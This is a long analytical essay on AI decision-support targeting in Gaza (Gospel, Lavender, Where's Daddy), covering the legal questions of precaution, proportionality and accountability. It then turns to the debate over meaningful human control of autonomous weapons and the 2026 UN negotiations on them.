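In the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Israeli software reportedly recommended targets, and people approved and carried out the strikes. This is the most widely reported use of AI in targeting, and it involved decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. Enough is publicly known about the orders to ask whose reasons the strikes followed.

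### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Much of the public account comes from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew). The article drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Gospel processes intelligence data and recommends places to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. The file on each home states how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that its AI-based targeting unit produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had at times found only 50 a year in Gaza.

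Lavender marks people instead of buildings. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that Lavender learned from data on known militants and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

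Where's Daddy tracked the people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's home. It is used in the later steps of the targeting cycle, to find and locate a target for attack. Gospel and Lavender are used earlier, in target development. IEMed (2025) likewise describes them as aids to building files that the military then analyses before any strike.

### The reported figures and the denials

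The table compares the main figures in Abraham's article of 3 April 2024 with the position of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). That position comes from IDF (2024), a statement the military last updated on 19 October 2026.

| Subject | What officers told Abraham | What the IDF states |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 37,000 at the peak | Lavender is a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
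| Wrongly marked | About 10% | Nobody may identify a target from the database alone |
| Review of a junior target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | An analyst examines the intelligence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target |
| Civilian deaths permitted per strike | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess the expected advantage and harm of each strike individually |

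The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require an analyst to examine every target and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on one.

Some of the claims are harder to reconcile. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The IDF also said in November 2023 that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says that neither tool can generate targets on its own.

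The IDF describes Lavender as a database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) infers from the IDF's description that the computer adds people to it automatically, according to criteria that analysts set beforehand. A database that works this way still sorts people into likely militants and others.

The officers' account has weaknesses too, because they are anonymous and the military has not given outsiders access to the software. The 10% and 20-second figures come from one investigation. The number of permitted civilian deaths has better support, because The New York Times reported a limit of 20 in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials.

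### What investigators added in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* used figures from a classified Israeli database. By May 2025, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants, including probable cases, while Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 dead. Based on those figures, about 83% of the dead would be civilians. Common Dreams reported that the IDF confirmed the database existed but disputed the figures.

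The army may not have identified every militant it killed. If it missed 5,000, the civilian share would still be about 74%. But the total includes deaths from ground fighting and from strikes that may not have involved AI, so it cannot show how many people died because of Lavender.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services after +972 Magazine revealed that the Israeli army stored millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on the company's servers. This supports the claim that Israel collected data on a mass scale, but not the claim that Lavender used those calls.

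By August 2026 the Gaza Health Ministry's death count had passed 73,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that UN commissions have said the campaign amounts to genocide, which Israel denies. Those findings concern the whole campaign rather than the targeting software.

### What the officers checked

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged 90% of the results correct. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining why the software had marked someone. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He did this dozens of times a day and said he had "zero added value as a human".

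B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Tracking requires that the officer would not approve the target if the man with the phone were a civilian. With this check, he would still have approved it, because he would have heard a man's voice. The check could only catch cases in which Lavender had marked a woman by mistake.

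The 10% error rate found in the sample also may not hold when the list changes. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating required for a strike. Suppose 10,000 people are above the original threshold and 10% of them are civilians. If a lower threshold adds 5,000 people, of whom 40% are civilians, the overall error rate doubles to 20%.

Abraham is also unclear about what the sample measured, calling it affiliation with Hamas in one place and membership of its military wing in another. Hamas governed Gaza, so a civil defence worker could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included such workers, which would make the software more likely to mark others like them.

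Checks were also missing later in the process. Bombs sometimes hit a target's home while he was away, because nobody had verified his location in real time. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later said that this seemed a serious decision, and that senior people did not make such decisions.

### What commanders and ministers wanted

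Before the war, the army reserved the category "human target" for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. After 7 October, it extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. Officers reported constant pressure to produce more targets, and one member of the targeting unit said superiors judged them by how many they generated. By 10 November, the army had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about four times the daily rate of the 2014 war.

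A count of targets is a poor substitute for a commander's intent, because it does not distinguish a brigade commander from a junior fighter whose death would change little. One of Abraham's sources called the junior fighters "garbage targets". Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on them, to save expensive ones. The IDF says that most of its munitions were precision-guided, which could be true even if officers used unguided bombs on junior fighters.

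The pressure may have come from the top. Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a Turkish news agency's summary of a +972 investigation, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours after the attacks on Gaza began. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000 and said he did not care about the targets.

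Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If the account of the cabinet meeting is accurate, the prime minister wanted a certain level of destruction before there were targets to justify it.

### How permissions changed after 7 October

The New York Times traced the new rules to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of locations in Gaza, according to Ynet. They could approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. On 8 October, another order limited the total number of civilians put at risk to 500 a day, but the military later removed that limit. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but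 maintained that its methods complied with the law, according to Country News.

Abraham's sources said the army had previously permitted no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then higher again. The army reportedly authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. By comparison, an American general said that in the campaign against Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and needed permission from the head of US Central Command.

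Faster target production made each of these permissions more dangerous. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike allows up to 1,000 deaths a year with 50 new targets a year, but up to 2,000 a day with 100 new targets a day. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but they show why a daily cap matters when software supplies the targets.

### What the law required

The IDF treats members of Hamas's military wing as lawful targets because they belong to an organised armed group. Abraham's sources did not dispute this, and one called it "clearly permitted". A strike on a junior militant at home is therefore not automatically unlawful. But the attacker must take feasible precautions to verify his identity and reduce the danger to his family, and must judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

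It is hard to see how the reported strikes, as the officers described them, met these duties. An intelligence source defended the brief checks by saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". This is a reason of convenience, and it would be stronger if the man were about to fire a rocket than if he were asleep in bed. Another officer said the army bombed suspects at home as a first option because it was easier to find them there, but the law requires an attacker to consider whether another time or place would spare the family.

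A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, whatever the militant's rank, is not a proportionality judgement. This objection fails if commanders assessed every strike individually, as the IDF maintains. The records of those assessments would show whether they did, but the IDF has not published them.

The Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition, which could feed data to Lavender, can identify a person but cannot tell whether he is hors de combat and therefore legally protected from attack. The software could still match a badly wounded militant's face to his entry in the database.

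Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in Lavender itself. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a weapon review, and that the problem is more how armed forces use them in the targeting cycle. The case against Where's Daddy is stronger because officers described its purpose as finding marked people at home.

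### Faulty software or permissive orders

On one reading, the software failed to track human reasons. The army wanted to target militants, but Lavender also marked police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

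The other reading is that the software faithfully carried out permissive orders. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, took this view in The National (2024), saying that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules".

Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills the marked man and ten civilians in his house, and Lavender marked ten of the men wrongly. The ten mistaken strikes kill 110 civilians, counting the wrongly marked men, and the other 90 strikes kill 900. Perfect software would have prevented 110 of the 1,010 civilian deaths, about 11%, while an order forbidding strikes that would kill ten civilians would have prevented all of them.

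Strikes also changed when orders changed. B. said the limit of five made attacks "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. According to another officer, the army stopped bombing junior militants at home after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Some very deadly attacks did not depend on an algorithm choosing the target. Truthout describes a strike that levelled a residential block to kill one Hamas commander and killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children.

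On the reported figures, permissive orders therefore explain more of the deaths than Lavender's errors do. The software still contributed to the deaths, because without it analysts could not have prepared files on tens of thousands of junior militants, and the permission to kill 15 civilians for each would have applied to far fewer strikes. The IDF argues in the NZ Herald that its tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Even if they reduced it in each strike, they could have increased it across the campaign by making many more strikes possible.

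The strikes also tracked only some of the relevant reasons. They closely followed the commanders' reasons, which were how many targets they wanted, how many civilian deaths they permitted and which bombs they could spare. If the officers' account is right, the strikes did not respond well to the legal questions of whether a particular man was a militant and whether his death was worth the lives of his neighbours.

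### Comparing human and machine error

B. said he trusted Lavender's statistics far more than the judgement of a soldier grieving for a friend. Kevin Jon Heller similarly predicted in 2023 that autonomous weapons would identify targets more accurately than soldiers because they lack human emotions and biases.

Bo replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. People choose the training data and the features, and the software then influences what people decide. When a civilian is killed because he has his brother's phone, the software linked the phone to the wrong man, a policy removed the check that might have revealed this, and an officer approved the strike. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates, since armed forces do not publish reliable figures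 for human mistakes.

The Gaza reports support Bo on the first point. Another of Abraham's sources said the policy on civilian casualties had "an element of revenge". Using Lavender, which has no emotions, did not keep anger out of the orders people gave about its targets.

Bo's reply still allows some comparisons. Researchers could take a target list that analysts made with the software and one that they made without it, and check both against the same later evidence. This would compare two combinations of people and tools, which is the choice armies face. Nobody has published such a comparison for Gaza.

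### Criminal responsibility

Heller and Bo also disagree about blame. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank normally commits no war crime. Heller infers that an accountability gap for AI mistakes matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo answers that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that the word "mistake" can hide failures of the whole targeting process. An analyst can blame a low casualty estimate on pressure from a commander, while the commander blames the estimate. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems.

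Officers who knew Lavender's error rate are in a different position from Heller's soldier. In Kozlovski's example, a manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of biased software. He is hard to blame for the discrimination because he justifiably believes that the software is sound and cannot see how it reached its advice. The officers could not explain Lavender's ratings either, but they reportedly knew that one in ten was wrong. If the errors were independent, an officer who approved 50 such targets would have a 99.5% chance of approving at least one man whom Lavender had marked wrongly. Yet he could say of each target that the man was probably a militant, which makes prosecution difficult because war crimes often require intent or knowledge about the particular victims.

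Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose two ways to address the problem. Courts could treat software as a "digital subordinate", making commanders responsible for its output much as they are for their soldiers' crimes. Under this approach, developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too. Courts could also punish people as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. Scharf and Bazzy prefer these approaches to strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty state of mind.

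Accessory liability fits the reports better, because it concerns what people knew about the software. The idea of a digital subordinate is more strained, because command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot intend one or be punished for it. The idea may also be unnecessary, because if commanders ordered disproportionate strikes, prosecutors could charge them for those orders without giving the software any legal role. Prosecutors would still need the orders and evidence of what the commanders expected from each strike.

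### What the case implies for autonomous weapons

Bo cites Richard Moyes and a co-author, who observe that a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can work much the same way until the moment of attack. If an officer approves every man the software marks, replacing the officer with automatic approval would change little. The reports from Gaza are therefore good evidence against a rule that requires only that a person approve each strike.

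The Gaza cases are weaker evidence about how well an autonomous weapon would choose targets. Lavender searched records about named people, while the munition in the bridge mission reacts to what its sensors detect within 40 minutes. We cannot infer from Lavender's errors with borrowed phones how often that munition would mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Analysts in Gaza could also have examined each target before the strike if their orders had required it, whereas the munition's operator cannot do so at launch.

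Removing people from the process would also remove witnesses. The public knows about the 20-second checks because officers who made them spoke to a journalist. If a weapon had chosen the targets by itself, investigators would depend much more on records that the armed force controls.

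## When in the targeting cycle human reasons must take effect

The officers in Gaza who reportedly checked a target for 20 seconds acted late in the targeting cycle but decided very little. The operator in the bridge mission may study the area for hours before launch but, without a radio link, cannot act on anything that happens after it. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether a careful decision made early can replace one made close to the attack.

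### Deciding before launch

Mark Roorda's view is that NATO's targeting procedures give commanders enough control. A good argument for it is that lawyers and intelligence staff have time before launch to question the sources, compare weapons and estimate civilian harm, while a gunner with ten seconds does not. If decisions made in planning determine what the weapon does, a last-second approval may add little.

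The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends a similar position. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful human control requires people only in the policy loop.

Commanders can narrow what the weapon might do. Some limits come from the hardware, since a weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Others come from the choice of place, time and target settings. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home. The commander could also require a camera match where traffic is mixed, or switch off the vibration sensor where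 soft ground muffles the tanks.

Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending". If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, the soldier is the author of each strike. Wood thinks this is still true if the weapon hits a bulldozer, provided the soldier knew of the risk. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, when civilians might also be inside.

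Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people defer to a machine's recommendations. Decision-support systems are the main example because they usually give an answer before the person has formed one. This explains why an approval seconds before a strike can be nearly worthless. But the difference depends on how people use a system as well as on its type. An officer also offloads the decision by launching the munition with its factory settings, without asking what else is in the box.

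Wood also argues that demanding direct control over each attack amounts to a "ban in disguise", because it would rule out many missile defences and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads. This is a fair objection to a single rule for every weapon, but it does not show that a munition that searches for 40 minutes needs no later decision.

### The thermostat objection

Wood's argument against tracking starts with an office thermostat set to 72 °F (22 °C). It switches the heating and cooling on and off by itself, but the person who set it controls the temperature. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming and might fall ill in a cold room, there is a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to it.

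Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat. It measures how warm its owner feels and learns from experience, so when the owner wears a thick sweater, it cools the room and the colleague suffers. The owner can change the settings only early in the morning. Wood maintains that the thermostat is still under meaningful human control and that the owner has merely neglected a duty, perhaps out of forgetfulness. If so, a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking the relevant moral reasons.

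The example proves less than Wood thinks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together, so the owner can supply the responsiveness that the thermostat lacks. If the owner knew about the visit in the morning but forgot about it, the owner had control and used it carelessly. But suppose the colleague calls at noon to announce the visit. The owner now knows the reason for a warmer room and wants one, but can do nothing until the next morning. It is hard to see how the owner still controls the temperature at that afternoon's meeting.

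The call at noon is like the tents that displaced families pitch around the hospital 12 minutes after the munition's launch. Wood accepts that unsupervised weapons are "utterly outside of human control" while they are deployed. Responsibility for the decision to launch remains, and that is a matter of tracing. Wood's example is good evidence that people can remain responsible after they lose the ability to respond, but it does not show that the ability is unnecessary.

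Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons. That is true of the weapon by itself, but the law does require people to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. How an army prepares can determine whether they are able to do so.

### The assumption of good faith

Wood assumes throughout that states, companies and soldiers try to obey the law. Otherwise, Wood argues, no rule would matter and studying human control would be pointless.

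Many people neither obey every rule nor ignore them all, so it makes sense to design rules for people who mostly mean well but are in a hurry. The officers in Gaza who reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when targets ran short may still have believed they were acting lawfully. Requiring officers to record why a 40-minute search was short enough could restrain those under that kind of pressure, although it would not restrain someone who meant to kill civilians.

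The assumption also makes Wood's standard of control rather low. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is using it criminally but still has meaningful control over it. A weapon can be under control by this standard during an attack that nobody should have launched. Wood accepts this and treats control as a minimum condition, to which law and ethics add others.

In practice Wood asks for much more. Operators must be competent, responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time, and Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. These demands are close to those of critics who reject Wood's theory.

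### Control spread over the whole cycle

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, has argued that the debate concentrates too much on the last person to act before an attack. In practice, armed forces spread control across many people and procedures. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates from a headquarters may never see the target, which others have already checked. Most people would not conclude from the pilot's limited knowledge that the bombing was outside human control.

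This describes modern warfare better than the image of one person pulling a trigger. It also shows where to intervene if something goes wrong. If bombs keep hitting the wrong houses because the target files are out of date, updating the files may help more than adding another check in the cockpit.

Distributed control can fail because no one is responsible for acting on new information. In the case of the tents, a drone analyst might see the families, and a second officer might enlarge the circle around the hospital in a database. If neither has the task of telling the munition's operator, the munition strikes beside the tents even though people at the headquarters know about them and everyone has done their own job. To meet the tracking condition, the headquarters needs to name someone who must act on relevant news after each phase, and that person needs a way to reach the weapon.

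### A decision close to each attack

Other writers insist that humans decide late in the targeting cycle. Peter Asaro wants a person to judge each use of lethal force individually. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, argued in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that law and ethics require humans to make "near-time lethal decisions".

The best argument for having a person decide at the moment of attack is that some decisive facts do not exist earlier. For example, a planner at noon cannot know that a tank's crew will raise their hands at 12:31, but a person who decides at 12:31 can spare them.

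Even a late decision is limited by what the person knows, though, and "near" is vague. A long-range cruise missile can fly for more than an hour after someone chooses its target. If that delay is acceptable for a bridge but not for a bus, what counts as "near" must depend on how quickly the relevant facts change.

### How information ages

A simple model makes this dependence clear. It is an illustration and uses invented rates. Suppose relevant facts change at random at a constant average rate *r*. Divide a period *t* into *n* short intervals. The chance that nothing changes in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance that nothing changes in any of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*). The chance of at least one change is therefore

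1 − e^(−*rt*).

At one change every two hours on average, the chance that the operator's information is outdated is about 28% after 40 minutes and 4% after five minutes. For a shooter whose bullet flies for one second, it is about 1 in 7,200. Wood points out that wind can push a bullet off course without depriving the shooter of control, but the comparison seems limited because the operator of a munition that flies for 40 minutes is about 2,000 times more likely than the shooter to have outdated information at the end of the flight.

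Time should be counted from the last observation, not from the launch. If the operator relies on a photograph that was already 30 minutes old at launch, the chance of a change by the end of a 40-minute search rises to 44%. For the same reason, renewing the munition's permission every five minutes achieves nothing unless the operator also looks at new information.

A supervisor can reduce the risk without shortening the search. If a supervisor with a live picture noticed 80% of relevant changes in time to abort, the chance of an unnoticed change in 40 minutes would fall from 28% to about 6%. That is close to the risk of a five-minute unsupervised search. An army could choose either option, depending on whether it trusted its radio link.

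Real changes do not arrive at a constant rate. Roads fill when schools close, and an attack can bring ambulances and rescuers, so the rate after the first strike may be much higher than the planners assumed. Not every change makes a strike wrong, since a family that arrives 3 km from the nearest tank may be in no danger. The model therefore measures the chance that a decision rests on outdated facts, which is larger than the chance of an unlawful strike.

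### Limits on duration, area and targets

Commanders can also use the model to calculate *t* from the risk they will accept. If they accept at most a 10% chance of a relevant change, *t* can be at most −ln(0.9)/*r*, or about 12.6 minutes at one change every two hours. The 10% limit cannot be derived from a formula, and a commander should set it lower where a mistake could kill more people.

A smaller area lowers the rate *r*, because it contains fewer people and vehicles whose actions can change. If changes are spread evenly over the bridge mission's box, halving the box halves *r*, and the chance over 40 minutes falls from 28% to 15%. Halving the search time lowers the chance by the same amount. A smaller area does not protect against changes outside it, such as a secret offer of talks or the brigade's decision not to cross the river. Vehicles can also drive in from elsewhere.

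Limiting the types of target a munition may attack makes some changes irrelevant. Suppose that 60% of the relevant changes concern objects in temporary military use, such as buses that carry troops for an hour. If the munition may attack only tanks, those changes no longer matter, and the chance of a relevant change over 40 minutes falls to about 12%. The remaining changes include crews that surrender and tanks that the operator's own side captures.

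Together, the three limits (half the area, half the time and only tanks as targets) bring the chance down to about 3%. But if the munition finds tanks in proportion to the area and time it searches, it will find only a quarter as many. The commander can make up for this by launching four times instead of once, which destroys about as many tanks but requires people to look at the situation and decide each time.

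### Requirements that vary with the weapon and its surroundings

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) argues that no single level of human control suits every weapon and every use. It compares systems that meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The German MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome defend against incoming projectiles, and their autonomy has drawn little criticism at international meetings. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, detects little besides radars, and may strike after civilians have entered the area.

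The table applies the model to three invented settings, with nine hours as the longest search.

| Setting | Average time between relevant changes | Chance of a change in 5 minutes | In 40 minutes | In 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 2 days | 0.2% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Bridge mission | 2 hours | 4% | 28% | 99% |
| Busy town | 10 minutes | 39% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Planning before launch could be enough for a 40-minute search at sea. In a busy town, even a decision five minutes old would be unreliable, so someone would have to watch until the last moment or choose another weapon. Roorda and O'Connell could each be right about some attacks.

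Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to keep three roles, whatever the weapon: to act as a fail-safe, to remain accountable, and to make the moral decisions. By default, people would keep a high level of control over the selection and attack of targets. States, rather than individual commanders, would decide when less control is allowed. They could allow it for particular weapons and uses, but only if they agreed internationally that people would still keep all three roles.

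The strict default exists because commanders may not know how a weapon will behave or how quickly the facts will change. Even someone who knows all of a weapon's rules may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere as unpredictable as a city at war. Nobody has published figures for how quickly facts change on real battlefields. A commander who guesses that they change every two hours, when they change every ten minutes, will badly underestimate how much can change during a 40-minute search.

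Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions by consensus. One government could then block an exception for a rival's missile defences, even if everyone else considered them safe. States that depend on such defences would have little reason to join.

### What official texts demand

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves most decisions about timing to commanders. In the 2023 version, as Wood quotes it, "appropriate levels of human judgment" require, among other things, that trained operators be able to understand the weapon, see its status and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

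None of these requirements sets a maximum search time. A nine-hour search could satisfy the directive if the commander intended nine hours and had judged the risks properly.

In its August 2026 paper for the UN expert group, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a duty to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions. It also proposed two fixed limits of its own, restricting targets to those that are military by nature and banning the targeting of people. Both would lower *r* in the model, because a tank's status changes less often than a bus's or a soldier's.

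The expert group's report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, is vaguer about timing. Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited using weapons that operate without such judgement and control. A Reuters story in ThePrint shows that the phrase was still under discussion in March 2026. Wood thinks it had replaced "meaningful human control" because some states found the older term too political.

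By September the wording had become "control and human judgment". Read strictly, "human" now describes only the judgement, so a machine might provide the control. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The new phrase also lacks the word "context-appropriate", which had suggested that the requirement varies with the weapon and its surroundings.

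Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the references to control as setting no new legal standard and not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This reading is close to Wood's position. Other states could accept the report without sharing Türkiye's reading.

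The report draws one line between human and machine decisions. Its paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that under this description, people who pick out a particular formation to attack have chosen the target group. But he said that if they only name a class, such as armoured vehicles, and the weapon finds the members, the weapon selects the targets.

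By this definition, the munition in the bridge mission is an autonomous weapon, but the swarm that Just Security describes, launched at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, might not be. If relevant changes happen on average once every two hours, there is a 15% chance that something relevant has changed in those 20 minutes. The definition covers how specific a decision is, but not how recent it is.

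Aurel Sari raises another problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the components that find, validate and strike a target may change as the situation develops. Because the report's definition refers to components "operating together", anyone who must assess the weapon before launch may be unable to say exactly which combination is the weapon.

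The table compares the three approaches.

| Text | Before launch | After launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Testing, senior review and "appropriate" human judgement | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks | An internal policy the US government can change |
| ICRC proposals | An assessment of every strike that might follow; limits on targets, area and time | Users can supervise and deactivate the weapon | Proposals for a treaty |
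| Expert group's report | Control and human judgement; people can understand the likely effects | No fixed moment for a human decision | Agreed elements for a possible instrument |

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The report came out of 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and states disagreed about what to do with it. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the text. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and said that states should choose their own forms of human control. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's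 progress but was enough to start negotiations.

In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The Review Conference weakened this plan step by step. On the Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol", though Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what that was. It later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

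The compromise gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few of them could block one.

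The struggle over words reflected a dispute about whether existing law is enough. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to new prohibitions. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Some also see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people but not on machines.

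The existing rules apply, as Russia rightly says, but they do not specify when a person must make the legal judgement. States can count six strikes from one launch as one attack or as six. One government can therefore require a single decision before launch while another requires a decision during the flight for each strike, and both can claim to follow the same treaty.

Existing law may therefore contain all the right principles but lack the rule that operators and engineers most need. An instrument that only clarified the law could supply that rule, for example by requiring users to state how old their information may be when the weapon strikes, and to end the weapon's search once the information reaches that age. The delegates had discussed text that would "clarify" or "codify" existing law, but the final mandate has no clear content. For at least the next two years, each government will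 decide for itself how long before an attack the last human decision may come.
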